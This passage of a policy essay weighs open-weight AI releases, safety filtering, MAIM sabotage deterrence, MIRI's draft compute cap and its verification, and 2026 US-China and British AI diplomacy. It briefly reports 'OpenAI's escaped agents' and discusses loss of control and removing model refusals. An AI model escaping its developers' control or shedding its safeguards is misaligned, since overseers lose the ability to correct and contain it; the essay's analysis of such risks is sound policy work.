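Privacy is another reason. A hospital can run an open-weight model on its own computers and never send a patient's records to an AI company. It can also adapt the model to its own work and may save a lot of money. AISI paid $15.17 per task for Claude Opus 4.6 and an estimated $6.12 for the open-weight GLM-5.2 on hacking tasks that both models always solved. Competition from open-weight models presumably also limits what closed developers can charge. On 2 December, the Business Software Alliance, a trade group, cited lower costs when it asked American lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight models (Dille,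 2026, *Trade group urges lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight AI models*).

Some safety research is impossible without the weights, because researchers need to see or change what happens inside a model. AISI's Model Transparency team does this kind of work. Open weights also help defenders. Hugging Face, for example, used GLM-5.2 against OpenAI's escaped agents. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) argues that keeping both open and closed models available lets defensive tools spread more widely.

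Openness also spreads power, because if only closed models existed, a few companies and the governments able to pressure them would decide who may use the technology and for what. Most governments, universities and small firms will never be able to train a frontier model, and Just Security expects them to adapt open-weight models to their own languages and laws. If the United States stopped its own developers from publishing weights, these users would probably switch to Chinese models, and Chinese progress might not slow at all. Hedlin therefore wants the American government to make safer open-weight models a national priority.

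These are strong reasons to keep most models open, but weaker reasons to publish the few that could help someone start an epidemic or shut down a power grid. A hospital that summarises patient records does not need a model that can write browser exploits, and developers could give vetted researchers supervised access to a dangerous model's weights. Publishing a model would also spread power less than it seems, because a company or state with many chips can run thousands of copies while a village clinic runs one.

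Restricting only the most dangerous models would preserve most of the benefits of openness at first. But as models improve, a fixed threshold would gradually cover most new ones, while a threshold that rose with the frontier would allow the release of models with the dangerous ability it was meant to restrict. Supporters of openness conclude that society should rely on resilience to misuse instead, which is more plausible for hacking than for biological attacks.

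### Delays and built-in safeguards

Some developers already delay publishing their models' weights. Z.ai held back the weights of GLM-5.3 for two weeks to run safety checks, and Moonshot planned an 11-day delay for Kimi K3, which gave the British and American institutes time to test it. During the delay, the developer can still cut off users, or cancel publication if the tests go badly. Z.ai did publish the weights of GLM-5.3, even though the model was good at building exploits.

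A developer can test a model in two weeks, but that is rarely enough time to secure the systems the model could damage. In the earlier example with a four-month lead, the hospital would have needed another 86 days. A company that waited that long would risk being overtaken by competitors before it published its model, and the delay would achieve nothing if one of them published a similar model first. Long delays are therefore realistic only if several developers accept them.

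Developers can also build safeguards into a model during training. They usually teach it to refuse dangerous requests, but anyone who removes the refusals can still get at the dangerous knowledge. A more durable method is to keep that knowledge out of the training data. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues filtered text relevant to biological weapons out of the training data for models with 6.9 billion weights, then tried to restore the knowledge by training the models on up to 300 million tokens of such text. The filtered models resisted this more than ten times better than models with earlier safeguards, and the filtering caused no visible loss of other abilities.

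However, those models could still use dangerous information that someone supplied in a prompt, so an attacker with the right documents could get around the filtering. They were also tiny by today's standards, and a state could do far more retraining than the researchers tried. A much more capable model might infer some of the missing facts.

Filtering looks less promising for hacking. Moonshot says it removed hacking data from Kimi K3.1 Pro's training data, yet the model matched Claude Mythos 5 in AISI's tests. Outsiders cannot check how thoroughly Moonshot did this. But much of hacking is reading code, noticing mistakes and trying things until one works, and a developer cannot remove those skills without ruining the model's ability to program.

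## Deterrence and agreements between states

A government can punish its own developers for a careless release, but it can't make laws for a rival country. To restrain each other, the two governments have to agree on common rules or make threats. States can also act together against terrorists and criminals that none of them controls, by sharing intelligence and arresting people who operate across borders.

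### The nuclear comparison

The usual model for such an agreement is the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968. Countries without nuclear weapons promised not to build any, and the five recognised nuclear powers promised to share civilian nuclear technology and pursue disarmament. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency check that nobody diverts material from power stations to bombs. In 1963, President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons during the 1970s, but nine have them today.

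The comparison with nuclear weapons works best for computing hardware. A bomb needs enriched uranium or plutonium, which only large and expensive plants can make, and a frontier model needs thousands of chips that only a few companies can make. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) therefore treats AI chips as the counterpart of uranium. Inspectors can count both, and a large data centre is hard to hide from satellites.

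Nuclear-style material accounting works badly for finished models. If 25 kilograms of highly enriched uranium disappear from a store, inspectors can discover the loss, and the thief has enough for about one bomb. Someone who copies a model's weights leaves the original in place, so no stock is missing, and can make a thousand more copies for almost nothing.

Nuclear inspectors can also tell what uranium is for by measuring its enrichment. Most power stations use uranium enriched to between 3% and 5%, while weapons use about 90%. Nobody can take a similar measurement of an AI model, because finding a flaw in a hospital's software takes the same skill whether the user wants to fix the flaw or exploit it. In *AI risks from non-state actors*, Michael O'Hanlon of the Brookings Institution adds, in reply to Chan, that computers and biological laboratories lack the large, distinctive sites that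 make arms control easier. The Biological Weapons Convention still has no system for checking compliance.

The nuclear order also took a long time to build. The Non-Proliferation Treaty came 23 years after the first bomb, while leads in AI last months. In the OpenAI paper *AI and International Security*, Pruet, Makanju and colleagues (2026) call the early Cold War perhaps the closest parallel, and note that the world got through it with close calls and a lot of luck. They interviewed senior national security figures, none of whom was confident of knowing the best course of action.

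### Deterrence by threatened sabotage

Hendrycks, who studies AI safety, Schmidt, a former head of Google, and Wang, who founded the data company Scale AI, think rival states can restrain each other without a treaty. They call their idea Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the "mutual assured destruction" of the Cold War. The argument runs as follows:

1. Suppose one state tries to build superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than people at nearly all mental work. It might lose control of the system, which would endanger everyone. If it kept control, it could dominate every other state.
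2. Either outcome threatens its rivals' survival, so they will not wait to see which one happens.
3. Sabotaging an AI project is much easier than protecting one.
4. Any state that considers a bid for dominance should therefore expect its rivals to wreck the project, and should not try.

AI could weaken nuclear deterrence even without robot armies, by speeding up military research. Pruet and colleagues consider a scenario in which AI makes research on detecting submarines ten times faster from 2030. By 2040, the field would have made a century of progress at the earlier pace. Nuclear powers rely on hidden submarines to strike back after an attack, so a rival that could find them all would have much less reason not to attack.

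Hendrycks and colleagues also worry about how much risk a government would accept to stay ahead. Before the first atomic test, some scientists feared that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere, and the physicist Arthur Compton set the acceptable chance at three in a million. Leaders racing to build superintelligence might accept a chance of disaster above 10% because they think losing would be worse.

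The possible attacks escalate, beginning with spying on a rival's developers. A state could then secretly corrupt a training run or make chips fail more often, and after that openly launch cyberattacks on cooling systems or power plants. Physical attacks on data centres come next, followed by threats against things unrelated to AI. Burying a data centre would protect it from missiles, but construction would take three to five times as long and cost several hundred billion dollars, and insiders and hackers could still get in.

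Hendrycks and colleagues think states should agree not to build such defences. The United States and the Soviet Union made a similar agreement in 1972, limiting missile defences so that each stayed vulnerable to the other. Hendrycks and colleagues also recommend placing large data centres far from cities and using the threat of sabotage to demand inspections.

None of this deters terrorists, because they have no data centre to threaten. To stop them, *Superintelligence Strategy* proposes tracking AI chips to prevent smuggling, protecting the weights of the most advanced models, and having AI companies detect and block malicious use. It also recommends that states manufacture their own chips, partly because so many now come from Taiwan.

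### Whether the threat would work

A state can only deter a project it can detect. Jason Ross Arnold, a political scientist, argues in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) that intelligence agencies could miss a breakthrough or mistake ordinary work for one. The limits of satellite evidence support his concern. The top of Cottier and Bye's range was almost four times the bottom even for a site as large as Huawei's in Horinger, and photographs can't show what the chips are computing. A better training method may leave no visible trace.

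Spies could fill some of the gap. Hendrycks and colleagues think they could watch most AI companies by exploiting a single unknown flaw in Slack or the iPhone. But deterrence would then depend on developers having poor security. A developer that reached SL5 would be safe from thieves, but its government's rivals could no longer check that it wasn't about to build a superintelligence.

A compromise would be security that stops criminals but not leading states, which is roughly what OpenAI and Anthropic have now. But a state that can sabotage a model can usually copy it too. Hendrycks and colleagues list stealing weights as a form of covert sabotage, though a state that did this would spread the capability it was trying to contain.

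It is also unclear which projects would justify an attack. Hendrycks and colleagues worry most about an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do AI research with no human involvement. They imagine 10,000 copies of an AI researcher, each working at 100 times human speed. Even if this only sped up progress tenfold, a decade of development would take a year. But developers automate research gradually. If AI does 60% of a company's research this year and 80% next year, rivals have no obvious moment to act. David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit that Yudkowsky co-founded, argues in *Refining MAIM* (2025) that the proposal needs clearer thresholds before it could deter anyone.

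The most serious worry about MAIM is escalation. Nuclear deterrence threatens retaliation after an obvious attack, whereas MAIM requires a state to strike first, on the basis of an intelligence estimate, at a rival that may have nuclear weapons. Hendrycks and colleagues say each side's willingness to strike must be common knowledge. Yet they also recommend attacks that leave few traces, and point out that training runs fail unpredictably, which gives saboteurs cover. These failures could also cause a crisis by accident, because a government that expects sabotage may blame a rival for an ordinary bug.

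Even successful sabotage may not delay a rival for long. The Stuxnet virus, which American and Israeli agencies are widely believed to have written, destroyed about 1,000 of Iran's uranium centrifuges around 2010, and Iran replaced them within months. By the formula used earlier for chip controls, destroying half of a rival's compute would set it back by about 2.4 months on the central estimate, or by seven months if its methods stopped improving. A state that wanted to hold a rival back for years would have to attack repeatedly, risking war each time.

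MAIM is more convincing as a reason for the great powers to talk than as a way to slow proliferation. A government that fears sabotage has a reason to let inspectors in, and a rival that fears being overtaken has a reason to settle for inspections instead of attacking. The threat of sabotage might stop a giant secret project, but it leaves a large gap, because nobody would bomb a data centre to prevent a company from publishing the next open-weight model.

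### A cap on the largest training runs

Some researchers would replace the threat with a rule. Hendrycks and colleagues are sceptical of a voluntary halt, because armed forces want exactly the abilities that would trigger it, and because each side would suspect the other of continuing in secret. A draft treaty that MIRI published in November 2025, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, tries to answer the second objection by making verification a central part of the agreement. The United States and China would lead a coalition that limited training as follows:

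| Activity | Rule in MIRI's draft |
|---|---|
| Training a model with more than 10^24 operations | Banned |
| Training with between 10^22 and 10^24 operations | Allowed, with monitoring |
| Further training of an existing model with more than 10^23 operations | Banned |
| Owning a cluster more powerful than 16 H100 chips | Only in declared, monitored sites |

These limits are very strict. Training GPT-3 took about 3 × 10^23 operations in 2020, so a developer could still train a model with about three times as much computation. GPT-4 took roughly 2 × 10^25, twenty times the limit. The European Union's threshold for extra duties, 10^25, is ten times the level at which MIRI would ban training. People could keep using existing models.

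The chip limit helps enforce the training limit. An H100 performs roughly 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second in training, so a thousand of them would reach 10^24 operations in about a month, but 16 would need about five years. Someone with an undeclared cluster just below the chip limit therefore could not break the training ban quickly.

MIRI's draft also bans some research, including work on more efficient training methods. This is the hardest part to accept for anyone who values open science, since it would make pursuing certain ideas illegal. MIRI acknowledges that governments do not yet have the political will for such an agreement.

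### How a fixed cap loosens

Better training methods explain why the draft restricts research. Suppose the coalition sets the cap at 10^24 operations and never changes it, while the compute needed for a given result falls by a factor of three each year. After *t* years, a legal run at the cap achieves what would have taken

10^24 × 3^*t*

operations at the start. The table shows this figure, the cap that would be needed to keep the allowed capability constant, and what someone could achieve by running 16 undeclared H100s for a year.

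| Years after the treaty | What a run at the cap is worth | Cap needed to stand still | What 16 chips can do in a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 × 10^24 | 1 × 10^24 | 2 × 10^23 |
| 1 | 3 × 10^24 | 3.3 × 10^23 | 6 × 10^23 |
| 2 | 9 × 10^24 | 1.1 × 10^23 | 1.8 × 10^24 |
| 3 | 2.7 × 10^25 | 3.7 × 10^22 | 5.4 × 10^24 |
| 4 | 8.1 × 10^25 | 1.2 × 10^22 | 1.6 × 10^25 |
| 5 | 2.4 × 10^26 | 4.1 × 10^21 | 4.9 × 10^25 |

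A developer could legally match GPT-4's original training run after about two years and nine months, or after 16 months if efficiency improved tenfold a year, which is Ho's best guess.

The coalition could lower the cap every year, and MIRI's draft allows the thresholds to be changed. But by the fifth year the cap would have to be so low that 16 chips could reach it in about a week. Inspectors would then have to watch university departments and small companies as well as giant data centres, which is the problem Toner saw in permanent nonproliferation.

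The real cap would probably loosen more slowly than the table suggests. Developers find better methods by running experiments, and a treaty that banned large runs and some research would leave them with fewer experiments. Some improvements also help large runs much more than small ones. Nobody knows how much slower the loosening would be, because nobody has measured algorithmic progress when most of the work was illegal.

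### How inspectors would check

Verification would start at the factories. So few companies make advanced AI chips that inspectors could record each one as it left the production line and later check that it was still where its owner said it was. Chips sold before the treaty are harder to trace, especially smuggled ones, whose owners have no reason to declare them.

Knowing where a chip is doesn't show what it is being used for. In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), Yonadav Shavit proposed a way to find out. Each chip would occasionally store a record of the model weights it was working on. The developer would keep a log of its training runs, and inspectors would check that the records from randomly chosen chips matched the log.

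Random checks work well if the inspectors know about all the chips. Suppose a developer has declared 100,000 chips and secretly uses 1,000 of them for a banned run. If inspectors check 300 at random, the chance that they find at least one of the 1,000 is

1 − 0.99^300 ≈ 95%

They would have no chance of finding chips in an undeclared building. To find those chips, governments would rely on satellite pictures, power consumption data, spies and whistleblowers.

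Developers and armed forces would also object to foreigners reading their code. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that an AI system could inspect a site and report only whether it complied. They call this speculative. Both governments would have to trust the inspecting AI, and each would suspect the other of tampering with it.

Even perfect inspection of training would not prevent some ways of spreading a capability. A treaty can't recall weights that people have already downloaded, so GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3.1 Pro would stay in circulation. A hacker could keep using them, because running a finished model is not training. A developer could also improve an open-weight model by training it further on a stronger model's answers, as long as the training stayed below 10^23 operations. The Shanghai researchers who copied o1's reasoning used only 10,750 examples, and training on that many would fall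 well below the limit.

A cap would therefore do little about hacking skills that open-weight models already have. It could delay more dangerous abilities that nobody has published yet, and the delay would affect every developer at once.

### One joint project

States could also build advanced AI together. The idea goes back to the Baruch Plan of 1946, in which the United States proposed an international authority to own or manage all dangerous atomic work. The Soviet Union rejected it, in part because the Americans would have kept their bombs until the controls were in place. *Multinational AGI Consortium* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023) proposes a modern version in which a single institution backed by many governments would develop advanced AI, and its members would ban everyone else from doing so.

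A joint project would remove the main reason to skimp on safety in the race model, because its members would no longer be racing one another. It would also let each government see the work from inside, which makes secret bids less likely. However, it would need a ban on outside projects, which would require the same inspections as a cap. Its weights would be a prime target for theft, and thousands of people from rival countries would work near them. The project would also give enormous power to whoever ran it.

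A commission that advises the US Congress on China has recommended a national "Manhattan Project" for AI. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that China would see the site from space and try to sabotage the project rather than wait for the result. They add that a large share of the researchers such a project needs are Chinese nationals.

### Cooperation against terrorists and criminals

The United States and China could also agree on something much smaller. Both would suffer from an engineered epidemic or an attack on the financial system, whoever was behind it. Since 2019, the Brookings Institution and Tsinghua University have brought together American and Chinese experts to discuss AI and national security. Chan, one of the American participants, suggests three forms of cooperation:

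- **Common guidelines** would limit the help that models give with cyber, chemical and biological attacks. Otherwise, people refused by one country's models can simply turn to the other's.
- **Sharing information** about people who try to misuse models would help each side recognise patterns that cross borders.
- **Emergency hotlines** would let one government ask another whether it was behind an attack. A terrorist group might disguise an attack on the United States so that it seemed to come from China.

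People already try different models to find ones that refuse less, as in the chikungunya case. Shared guidelines would make this harder with closed models. Users can often remove the refusals from open-weight models, so the guidelines would also need to cover what a developer tests before it publishes the weights.

Information about hackers is more awkward to share, because some of the most capable hackers work for the two governments, and a list of suspicious accounts reveals how a company detects such accounts. Biology looks like a better place to start, because neither government gains if a stranger learns to make a virus.

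Qi Haotian, a Chinese participant, broadly supports Chan's proposals and thinks cooperation should begin with small practical steps, such as both countries adopting similar safeguards for chemical and biological questions. Qi also warns against "broad limitations on capability diffusion", which could hold back poorer countries. Washington's approach differs, since American chip controls are such a limitation. O'Hanlon doubts that small steps will be enough unless the major powers stop using advanced technology against each other.

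### The talks between the United States and China

The clearest commitments the United States and China have made are on communication. After Xi Jinping's visit to Washington in September 2026, each government published a text announcing a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both texts, which are almost identical, except that the American one says "super intelligence", President Trump's preferred name for the technology. The governments also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026).

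The alert channel between the U.S. and China may not work yet. In November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent gave no start date and did not explain how the alerts would be handled, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents* (2026). He also expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing models before release, according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) says the dialogue includes no commitment to slow AI development.

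Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Neither government has explained how this would work in practice (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026). The agreement extends an understanding from November 2024, when Xi and President Biden agreed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. It has little to do with proliferation, because it concerns how armies use AI rather than who can get it.

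Trump also said that the two leaders favoured "minimum guardrails" for AI but had not discussed what these would be, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). The same day, he said he opposed strong regulation. Three days earlier, his administration had announced the rule on remote access to chips. In the interview about Shenzhen, Bessent called a lasting American lead the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models.

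China has been more willing than the US to talk about losing control of AI. Xi used the September summit to urge that AI remain under human control, while Trump resisted new restrictions, according to The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026). Beijing then called its dialogue with the US an "important pathway" for advancing AI, according to The Express Tribune's *China says dialogue with US ‘important pathway’ for advancing AI* (2026). These statements have not required China to give anything up so far. It has not offered to cap training or to stop its companies from publishing the weights of models that are good at hacking, which is where a Chinese commitment would do most to slow proliferation.

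Regular talks may be worth having even before states can agree on a treaty. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) note in *Before the first AI crisis* that the September summit ended without a formal agreement on AI, and argue that the two governments need to make a habit of talking before a crisis. Washington and Moscow opened their hotline in 1963, five years before the Non-Proliferation Treaty was signed.

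### Britain's Manchester Compact

On 30 November 2026, the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called for an international agreement that humans must always keep control of AI. Britain takes over the presidency of the G20, a forum of major economies that includes the United States and China, in 2027. Burnham wants its members to agree a "Manchester Compact" based on four principles, which Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) sets out:

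- AI does what people want, and they can tell when it goes wrong and step in.
- Developers are open about the risks they know of and quick to report incidents.
- Independent experts can check how developers manage those risks.
- AI serves purposes such as science and medicine, and stays out of the hands of "bad actors".

Only the last principle concerns proliferation, and it is the vaguest. It has no rule on whether a developer may publish the weights of a model that can break into a company's network. The proposal also has no compute limit, inspectorate or penalties. These could be added later, but G20 declarations are not legally binding, and Trump's opposition to strong regulation makes a strict version unlikely.

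Burnham's warning rests partly on advice from AISI, which told him that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that no reliable evidence shows they will work on more powerful systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). AISI is due to publish proposed international standards before the G20 leaders meet in Miami in mid-December. These should clarify what the compact would require of a developer.

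At home, Burnham has created a cabinet committee on AI and put another £500 million into testing frontier models and defending public services. Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that a dedicated British AI law will have to wait for the international agreement.

| | Committed to | Only said or proposed |
|---|---|---|
| United States and China together | A dialogue on AI, a channel for reporting incidents, faster work on military crisis communications | Human involvement in major military decisions, undefined "minimum guardrails", exchanging testing methods |
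| United States alone | No limit on its own AI development | Keeping its lead over China |
| China alone | No limit on its own AI development | Keeping AI under human control |
| Britain | New standards from AISI, a cabinet committee, £500 million, a place for AI at the top of its G20 agenda | The Manchester Compact itself, with domestic law to follow |

Timing is a further problem for the compact. Britain's presidency only begins in 2027, when the National Cyber Security Centre expects open-weight models to match today's best closed ones. Even if leaders signed the compact that year and enforced it at once, it would probably come too late to keep today's hacking abilities scarce. It could still apply to whatever the leading developers build next.
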